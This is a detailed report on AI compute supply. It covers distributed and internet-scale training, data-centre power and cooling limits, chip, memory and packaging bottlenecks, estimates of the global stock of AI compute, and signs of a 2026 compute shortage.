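In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a training method for slower links. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change in its weights. The sites average these changes, apply the result to a shared model and start the next round from there. With 500 steps per round, they exchange data 500 times less often than in ordinary data parallelism. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the changes for one fragment of the model at a time while training continues, using only 4 bits per number.

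However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the average of their changes is not quite what a single run would have learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. Douillard and colleagues found no clear drop in performance with eight groups, but they compared scores on standard tests, which may be too noisy to reveal a small drop.

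Updates can also be sent at low precision. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that a very small model needed only 5 bits per number. Sending 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of updates the fibre could carry. Training also tolerated missing 2% of the exchanges. A 70-million-parameter language model tolerated a single bit per number early in training, but the simulation did not cover the later stages, when training may need more precision.

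Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites than ordinary training, because each site can generate attempts at a task with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only the text. The company Prime Intellect gathered attempts from more than 800 machines this way to train its INTELLECT-2 model. As reinforcement learning takes up more of developers' compute, slow links between sites will matter less.

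### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own sites from communities that train models over the internet with no central control. The largest internet run reported by March 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). By the rule of 6, this required about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round.

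The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were calculating 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter run over the internet. Each Covenant participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each change and 12 bits for its position, which took 146 times less data than sending every change at 32 bits. The participants saved what they left out and added it to later updates.

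The 5.5% loss covers only waiting time, not any reduction in how much the model learned per operation. Lidin and colleagues did not train the same model in a single data centre, so the full loss is unknown. They compared Covenant-72B with Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1 against 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). These results suggest that the method did not severely harm the model, but they can't rule out a moderate loss, since the two models learned from different data.

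*Agora* (2026) describes a newer, smaller public run, in which the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model with volunteers in May and June 2026, using 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Pluralis divides the model itself among the participants, so people can contribute with chips that don't have enough memory to hold all of it.

Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the largest conventional runs have grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI still does not expect internet runs to catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers cannot gather enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. Over 100 days, that would add up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run. A network with $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could manage about 3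 × 10^27 FLOP, but its owners would need a reason to spend that much on a shared model.

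## How power, cooling and construction limit data centres

Developers of leading models put as many chips as they can on one campus to avoid slow links between sites. The largest campuses use as much electricity as a city. Their size depends on how much power the owner can bring in, how much heat the cooling system can remove, and how fast builders can install the equipment for both.

### From the grid to the chip

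Electricity reaches a campus over a high-voltage transmission line. Before connecting a large customer, the grid operator studies whether nearby lines and power plants can carry the extra load, and it may have to build more of them first. The wait is five to ten years in many places, according to Spencer and Singh in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an April 2026 report from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Speculative requests lengthen the queue. In Texas, requests from large customers, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, although the state's demand has never exceeded 85 gigawatts.

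At the campus substation, transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of circuit breakers and switches, then routes the power and cuts off any part that develops a fault. On average, transformers take two to three years to arrive. Switchgear, diesel generators and large chillers usually take several months to two years. A campus can therefore open within two years only if its owner ordered the transformers early or took over a site that already had them.

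Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. If the grid fails, batteries immediately supply power for the few minutes that diesel generators need to start.

Power supplies convert the grid's alternating current to direct current, and small converters then lower the voltage to about one volt for each chip. At that voltage, a 1,000-watt chip draws about 1,000 amps, so the last converters have to be very close to it.

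Carrying power to the racks is also getting harder. Nvidia's racks drew about 13 kilowatts in 2020 and draw about 130 in the Blackwell generation. Nvidia has announced 600-kilowatt racks, which Spencer and Singh expect by 2027. At 400 volts, such a rack would need 1,500 amps. Doubling the voltage halves the current. Because a cable's losses grow with the square of the current, a cable with a quarter of the copper would then waste no more power. Manufacturers are therefore moving to 800-volt direct current. Some of the new converters use gallium, and China refines 99% of the world's supply.

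### From the chip to the air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how modern data centres remove it. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates that absorb heat from the servers, then passes the heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

Air is no longer enough to cool a 130-kilowatt rack. Removing the heat takes about 3 litres of water per second if the water warms by 10°C, but almost 11,000 litres of air per second for the same temperature rise.

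Outside the building, operators remove heat with either chillers with large fans or cooling towers. Towers use less electricity but consume water, because some of it evaporates. Seven towers at a Google building in Omaha can remove about 210 megawatts of heat, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking data centres. Cooling takes the most power on the hottest days, when many grids are already close to their limit, so engineers have to plan the grid connection for those days.

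### How many chips a gigawatt can run

A Blackwell rack draws 130 kilowatts and holds 72 GPUs, so each GPU accounts for about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the CPUs, memory and links in the rack. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, such as storage and the network between racks. It then multiplies by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses at hyperscalers, or by 1.4 at other companies. For a hyperscaler with a gigawatt of total power, this gives

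1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ (130/72 × 1.14 × 1.2) ≈ 405,000 chips

With the higher overhead, the number drops to about 347,000. Two other figures support the estimate. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that GPUs take about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, which at one gigawatt is enough for 400,000 chips at 1,000 watts each. Nvidia's planning figure for Rubin is also close to the estimate. A gigawatt of Rubin GPUs would be equivalent in computing power to about 3.5 million H100s.

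Many published figures give only "IT power", the power available to the computing equipment. A gigawatt of IT power runs about 486,000 Blackwell GPUs, and cooling them requires additional power.

Newer chips do more computation per watt, so computing capacity grows faster than power. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven (3.3-fold). The ratio between these growth rates matches the roughly 40% annual improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware.

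### The largest campuses in late 2026

The campus with the most power in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its IT power at 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so the true order could differ.

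Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity of any site, though it has less power than New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* pages put the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's.

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and the building, land and utility works for the other $12 billion. The last column of the table applies this average to the five largest planned campuses, so it doesn't reflect what each owner pays.

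| Campus | State | Planned IT power (megawatts) | Expected completion | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater | Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 | $86 billion |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,925 | 2028 | $73 billion |
| OpenAI Stargate | New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 | $67 billion |
| Meta Hyperion | Louisiana | 1,632 | 2028 | $62 billion |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,531 | 2027 | $58 billion |

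Epoch AI follows construction through satellite images, permits and company statements, and finds that the largest sites go from empty land to first operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a wider range for the sites Epoch AI tracks, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI assumes it takes another 150 days to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

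Campuses open in stages, so chips in one building can start running while the next is still being built. At Abilene, about 300 megawatts were operating in April 2026, less than half of the November figure. The fastest builders save time by reusing existing facilities. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened the first 140 megawatts of Colossus 1 in 122 days by putting it in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee.

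### Ways round a slow grid

Colossus 1 also shows how a company can start running a data centre without waiting for the grid. xAI ran it on more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines, then scaled these back after a 150-megawatt grid connection opened. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites University of Tennessee researchers who found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines.

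On-site generation needs a lot of spare equipment. Spencer and Singh report that a gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time because of breakdowns and maintenance. If a one-gigawatt data centre has ten 100-megawatt turbines, each available 95% of the time, all ten will be available together only 60% of the time. With fourteen, at least ten will be available 99.96% of the time. These figures assume that the turbines fail independently, but a break in a shared gas pipeline would stop them all. Spencer and Singh find that a one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines, or more.

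This spare capacity makes the electricity expensive. With less reliable turbines, it costs about $180–220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 for large industrial customers on the grid in Texas and Louisiana. Electricity for a site drawing a full gigawatt all year would cost about $1.2 billion more at $200 than at $60. But the site's servers and networks cost roughly $20 billion, so if they last five years, each idle year wastes about $4 billion. A developer would therefore gain by paying the higher price if doing so got the site running a year sooner.

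However, new turbines may not arrive any sooner than a grid connection, because the wait for them is about five years. The leading manufacturers can make 50–60 gigawatts of turbines a year, and US customers alone ordered about 54 gigawatts in 2025. Spencer and Singh used satellite images to check 50 gigawatts of planned on-site plants and found that construction had not begun on 75% of that capacity in February 2026. They expect data centres worldwide to have 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030, which could supply 9–20 gigawatts of demand after allowing for spare turbines. In the United States, on-site gas generation would cover only 6–13% of the growth in data-centre capacity.

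Some developers use piston engines or fuel cells instead. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas without burning it, so they suit places with strict limits on noise and air pollution, but they usually still need a gas pipeline. Technology companies have also signed preliminary agreements for 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, but the first are unlikely to operate before about 2030.

Flexible demand could free far more power without new plants. Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky reports that US data centres could free up 76 gigawatts on the grid by partly shutting down at peak times, which would cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%. That cut equals a full shutdown for about 22 hours a year, so the lost computing time would be small. But operators promise customers constant service and cannot choose when the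 peaks come. Batteries could help with short peaks, but most run out after a few hours. The 76 gigawatts is also a national total, and the local line at a particular site may already be full.

Moving to another region can help. Texas lets prices attract new power plants, and Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the state's peak solar output rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025. But few countries have enough electricity for many campuses of this size. According to Epoch AI (2025), the world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which equals 5% of average electricity demand in the United States, 2.5% in China and 90% in the United Kingdom. Even in the United States, developers mostly build near cities. Spencer and Singh found that 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction were within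 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

### Why training makes power draw swing

The chips in a training run calculate and exchange results in step. Calculating takes more power than waiting for data, so the whole cluster's power demand rises and falls as the chips switch between the two. Demand also drops suddenly when a failed chip stops the run. Inspectors might use these patterns to tell what a data centre is doing.

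Spencer and Singh cite an AI training block whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. Once running, a typical on-site gas turbine can raise its output by about half its capacity per minute. A 30-megawatt turbine would therefore need about 96 seconds to match the jump, almost 400 times as long as the jump itself took. If the data centre is connected to the grid, such swings can disturb the voltage for other customers and damage equipment unless they are smoothed.

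To smooth such a jump while the turbine catches up, a battery would have to supply only about 320 kilowatt-hours, roughly what four or five electric cars can store, but it would need to deliver 24 megawatts almost at once. Engineers use capacitors, which can charge and discharge very quickly, to absorb changes that last milliseconds, so that the batteries don't have to cycle constantly. The batteries handle slower changes and provide backup power. Spencer and Singh expect data centres to have 20–25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

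Software can also keep the power draw steady by giving the chips pointless calculations to do during pauses. This wastes electricity, so it's a poor choice for a site that is already short of power.

### Local opposition and electricity prices

Opposition to data centres grew quickly in the United States in 2026. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). State politicians also became less keen to attract data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted 473 bills on data centres in the 2026 legislatures. About 11% of them dealt with creating or increasing incentives, down from 32% in an earlier count.

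Maine came close to a statewide pause on projects above 20 megawatts (Governing, *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers*, 2026), but the governor vetoed it. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose one when Governor Kathy Hochul paused new data centres above 50 megawatts for a year while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. More than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in the state (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). In early December, a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

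The effect on total construction is hard to measure. Spencer and Singh cite a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents helped block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, $98 billion would build roughly 3 gigawatts of AI data centres. The count predates the 2026 state measures and combines cancelled projects with delayed ones, which may still go ahead. None of the five largest planned campuses is in New York, but the pause could matter more if other states copied it. Long and Webb (2026) describe this as the industry's main fear in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*.

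Electricity bills are a major source of the anger, though the evidence that data centres raise prices is mixed. Wholesale prices in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Ostrovsky reports that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase, or about 19 percentage points, to data centres. Some observers blame PJM's forecasts of future demand instead. Texas, which has also gained many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices, had a much smaller increase.

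Data centres can also lower electricity prices by spreading the fixed costs of the grid over more customers. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew faster tended to have lower average retail prices, but state averages can hide increases near a particular cluster of data centres. Regulators or utilities in 24 states have approved or proposed rules to make large customers carry more of the risk, such as minimum bills for up to 20 years and fees for closing early. These rules protect utilities from losses if a data centre closes, but households may still pay some of the cost.

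### Whether power is scarcer than chips

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add barely 15 gigawatts a year of power capacity that grid operators can count on at peak demand, which data centres will have to share with factories and all other new customers. It expects the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027.

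The supply of AI chips could outgrow the power the US grid is due to add. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. If half of those servers went to the United States, they would need about 17 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is more than the grid is due to add.

Ostrovsky expects US supply to keep up with demand anyway, because electricity costs little compared with chips and developers will pay extra to get it quickly. SemiAnalysis's figures cover only reliable grid power, so they leave out on-site plants and data centres that agree to shut down at peak times. The 76 gigawatts that flexible demand could free would equal about five years of SemiAnalysis's forecast additions. Builders have also repeatedly broken the record for the largest campus.

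Official forecasts show slower growth. Spencer and Singh project that electricity use by all the world's data centres will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of global demand. AI-focused data centres would use about 465 of those terawatt-hours, an average of 53 gigawatts. Ostrovsky calculates that US AI data centres alone could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030 if recent trends continue. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about chip supply. Spencer and Singh assume that yearly chip shipments will grow only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, which looks low if TSMC roughly triples its packaging capacity by 2027, as reported.

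A general shortage of power seems unlikely so far, although many individual sites are waiting for it. If power were already a tighter limit than chips worldwide, finished chips would be piling up in storage, but in late 2026 buyers were still competing for chips, memory and packaging. Power could become the tighter limit around 2028, when new chip and memory plants are due to raise output. A gas turbine ordered in late 2026 would not arrive until about 2031.

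## How fast the total supply of AI compute can grow

New AI compute needs silicon, packaging, memory and power, and someone has to pay for it. The scarcest of these inputs sets the total:

new compute in a year = the smallest of what silicon, packaging, memory, power and money each allow

### Which input binds in which year

Converting each input into H100-equivalents makes them comparable. Nvidia's B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s. In 2025 the world had enough packaging for 9.7 million B300s, or 24 million H100-equivalents, and enough memory for 7.7 million B300s, or 19 million H100-equivalents. TSMC's 5-nanometre wafers could have supplied over 100 million H100-equivalents, but only if phone and PC makers had received none of those wafers.

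Actual output in 2025 was about 13 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year to about 20 million. Output fell short of the memory limit partly because many of the chips were designs that get less computing power from the same parts. An H200 needs 141 gigabytes of memory for each H100-equivalent, while a B300 needs 115.

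It is hard to name a single input that limited the supply of AI compute in 2025. AI chips used almost all the packaging early in the year and almost all the memory at the end. But Epoch AI estimates about a 0% chance that the four largest chip designers needed more than the year's total supply of packaging, and about a 5% chance for memory. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. The two accounts are compatible, because a company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

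In 2026, packaging, memory and investment limit the supply of new AI compute to roughly similar amounts. If packaging capacity averages 80,000–100,000 wafers a month, it is enough for B300s equivalent to 36–46 million H100s. Analysts expect memory production to support at most 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year, which is about 14 million Blackwell GPUs or 35 million H100-equivalents. The five largest US cloud companies plan to invest almost $700 billion, and Epoch AI expects all AI investment to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including buildings, those sums would buy 22–32 million H100-equivalents.

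Wafers are also in short supply, though TSMC doesn't publish how many it sets aside for AI. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

Power is nearly as tight a limit as chip supply. Blackwell chips equivalent to 35 million H100s need about 35 gigawatts, more than all the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025. Morales (2026) calls power grids the real bottleneck in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, an article on a November report from the International Energy Agency. TSMC's C.C. Wei has said the bottleneck is his company's wafers. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said it "goes back and forth", and that in 2026 it was chips again.

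How fast supply can grow in 2027 depends on how quickly Nvidia's Rubin GPUs replace Blackwell. A Rubin GPU has as much memory as a Blackwell B300 and needs about as much power, but it counts as 8.8 H100s. If 25 gigawatts of servers were all Blackwell, they would provide 35 million H100-equivalents; if they were all Rubin, they would provide about 120 million. The table gives rough limits in millions of H100-equivalents. Its last row assumes that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently.

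| Input | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 24 | 36–46 | 70–190 |
| Memory | 19 | 35 | 35–120 |
| Money | not a limit | 22–32 | 48–81 |
| Actual sales or trend | 13 | 33 | 83 |

The packaging figures for 2027 assume that capacity rises steadily to 200,000 wafers a month and that each wafer holds sixteen B300s or twelve Rubins. The money figures assume spending of $1 trillion to $1.7 trillion and 49% more performance per dollar than in 2026. Memory and leading-edge silicon look like the tightest physical limits in 2026, and either memory or money looks like the tightest limit in 2027. The ranges are too wide to tell which limit is tightest. The figures also greatly overstate Rubin's lead for work that uses 16-bit numbers.

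### From sales figures to a count of compute

Nobody publishes the world's total stock of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates it mainly from revenue. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing equipment every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For example, sales of the H100 and H200 outside China came to about $126 billion by October 2025, which is 4.2 million chips at about $30,000 each. Epoch AI then converts each count into H100-equivalents.

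Nvidia's shipment figures provide one check on this method. Its chief executive said it had shipped 4 million of those chips and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million of those chips and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, and because each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, the gap comes to more than a million H100-equivalents.

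Other companies disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements. It estimates the price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium are the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* pages give ranges that typically span a factor of two.

The estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 has already replaced the January 2026 figure of more than 15 million. Both count delivered chips, which may not be running yet. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but most of the stock is so new that this makes little difference.

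Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute in chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

The burst of sales in 2023 explains much of the difference. When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches that rate. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year from 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, the stock would grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

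Sales growth may have slowed further during 2026, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of July. Meanwhile, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### More chips and better chips

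Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, and the average chip was about 21% faster, so the total computing power shipped roughly doubled (1.65 × 1.21 ≈ 2).

For the whole market, growth in spending is easier to separate from growth in performance per dollar. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 2.5 times a year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5), which matches the growth in sales. On a logarithmic scale, performance per dollar accounts for about 43% of the growth and higher spending for the rest.

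Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Some of the past gains came from using fewer bits per number, and Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains of this kind by 2025. If performance per dollar grew only 30% a year, spending would have to grow 92% a year to keep compute sales growing 2.5-fold a year.

### How long training runs can outgrow the stock

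The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, almost twice as fast as the stock. They can do this only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The time left depends on how large that share can get:

years left = ln(largest possible share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(growth of runs ÷ growth of stock)

xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in 2025, when the stock was around 11 million, so the run took up about 1% of it. Suppose that one company could someday control 30% of the world's compute and use a third of it for a single run. The largest possible share would then be 10%. With runs growing fivefold a year and the stock 2.6-fold, they would reach that share in about three and a half years, around the end of 2028. A limit of 25% would add only about a year and a half. Longer runs would buy some extra time, since the formula assumes that each run lasts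 equally long.

Companies' total compute is also growing faster than the world's. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at that time. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, they would reach 80% in a little over three years. Other companies will also want chips, so OpenAI and Anthropic's growth would probably have to slow before then.

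After that, a leading developer's compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. To maintain the old pace, the total amount of compute sold would have to quadruple every year. With performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. AI investment is already approaching 1% of the world's economic output, so two years of such growth would take it to about 7%. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has by then started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

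### Forecasts against events

In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted how much AI compute would exist through 2027. It supported *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Dean expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, as chips became 1.35 times as efficient and factories produced 1.65 times as much chip area each year. The forecast was 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

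The first of these figures was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million, but partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. Dean overestimated the supply at the end of 2024, at 8.5 million when Epoch AI's figures imply about 7 million, and underestimated the growth that followed. The forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027 now looks low. Yearly sales need only double in 2026 and again in 2027 to raise the total from 20 million to 100 million, and they have been growing faster than that.

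Dean's forecast has been less accurate about what would limit compute than about how much compute there would be. It correctly named packaging and memory as bottlenecks but called a shortage of processor wafers "very unlikely" before 2028, and wafers were already short by 2026. Dean also expected AI data-centre spending of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and actual spending is almost a year ahead of that.

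*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need about 2 million chips, or 1–27% of that year's production. The range is wide because production in 2030 could fall between 7.4 million and 144 million chips. Annual production has probably passed the low end already, since the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, most of them in the previous two years.

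The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, cites forecasts that the largest training runs could use 125 times as much compute by 2030 before shortages of energy, chips or data stopped their growth. That would be growth of 3.3 times a year over four years, down from the recent five times a year. A run 125 times the size of Grok 4's would use about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Finishing it in 100 days with 8-bit numbers, at 40% utilisation, would take about 9 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly half of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025 but 9% of Dean's total for 2027, so chip supply is unlikely to prevent such a run.

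Power forecasts for such runs have become outdated faster. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) forecast that the largest runs in 2030 would need 1–5 gigawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had already passed 1 gigawatt by November 2026.

### Signs of a shortage in 2026

Rental prices are among the clearest signs that compute is scarce. The price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by around 30% between November 2025 and April 2026, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. The rent for an old chip should normally fall by about a third a year, because new chips offer about 49% more performance per dollar each year. But customers who couldn't get newer chips were renting older ones. Amazon had nearly sold out of capacity on its Trainium2 chips and had already taken reservations for much of Trainium4, due in 2027.

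AI companies also rationed their products. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours and blocked some outside tools from its flat-rate plans. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged to 4 million developers a week. These decisions could have had other motives, such as Sora's cost. But Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which is hard to explain unless it badly needed the chips.

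By late November, data-centre space was also in short supply. Cawley (2026), in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*, reports that AI companies were taking new space as soon as builders finished it, and that vacancies were still falling worldwide.

Part of the 2026 shortage comes from capacity that TSMC and the large memory makers chose not to build. CNAS found that these companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off the AI boom by then.

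Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of tokens with demand. It models how fast all GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI adjusted the calculation to match 111 real tests of a similar model. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in long tasks for AI agents, they could generate only 500 million a second.

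Epoch AI estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, based partly on how much software engineers use AI at companies such as Meta and Apple. By this estimate, supply was ample for short requests but possibly far too small for long ones. Demand has been growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months.

Demand is the weakest part of this comparison. Token counts leave out the size of the model that produced the tokens, and if prices rose, many users could switch to smaller models, which are improving quickly. A compute shortage might therefore make the best models expensive while still leaving most people able to use models as good as last year's best.

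### If the money runs out first

The opposite risk is that investors stop paying before the factories catch up. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. These five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the whole build-out would slow if two or three of them decided to spend less.

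The sums are large compared with AI revenue. Servers and networks make up about two thirds of a data centre's cost, so $1 trillion of spending buys roughly $680 billion of them. If they last five years, they lose about $137 billion of value a year. Three years of spending at that rate would raise the annual loss to over $400 billion, not counting electricity, staff or profit. Anthropic's sales had reportedly reached an annual rate of about $45 billion by May 2026. Advertising, recommendation systems and ordinary cloud customers also use these chips and help pay for them, but AI revenue would still have to grow several-fold to cover these costs.

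Anthropic's annualized revenue was only $9 billion at the start of 2026, and Epoch AI notes that no company of its size has ever grown faster. But a chip shortage in 2026 is weak evidence that there will be one in 2028. Chipmakers expanded in response to the shortage after the Covid-19 pandemic, then found that customers had ordered the same chips twice. New memory and logic plants are due to raise output in 2028, so a fall in spending around then would leave the industry with more chips than it could sell.

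The table shows how the stock, in millions of H100-equivalents, would change at different levels of spending. It assumes sales of 33 million in 2026 and a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar.

| Spending after 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 53 | 140 | 2,200 |
| Stays flat | 53 | 103 | 450 |
| Stays flat in 2027, then halves | 53 | 103 | 280 |

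The growth in the top row is unlikely to last until 2030. At that pace, the stock of chips would need about 600 gigawatts by then, roughly the average US electricity demand, even if chips become 40% more energy-efficient every year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, predicts 370 gigawatts by 2031 even allowing for a slowdown, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. It estimates that the world's lithography machines could in theory support more than twice that, so money, memory and power would probably run short before lithography capacity does.

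Flat spending is closer to what the International Energy Agency expects. Morales reports that the agency forecasts $4 trillion in spending by 2030, or about $1 trillion a year if spread over four years. With flat spending, the stock of AI compute would still grow more than eightfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, because buyers would keep adding better chips.

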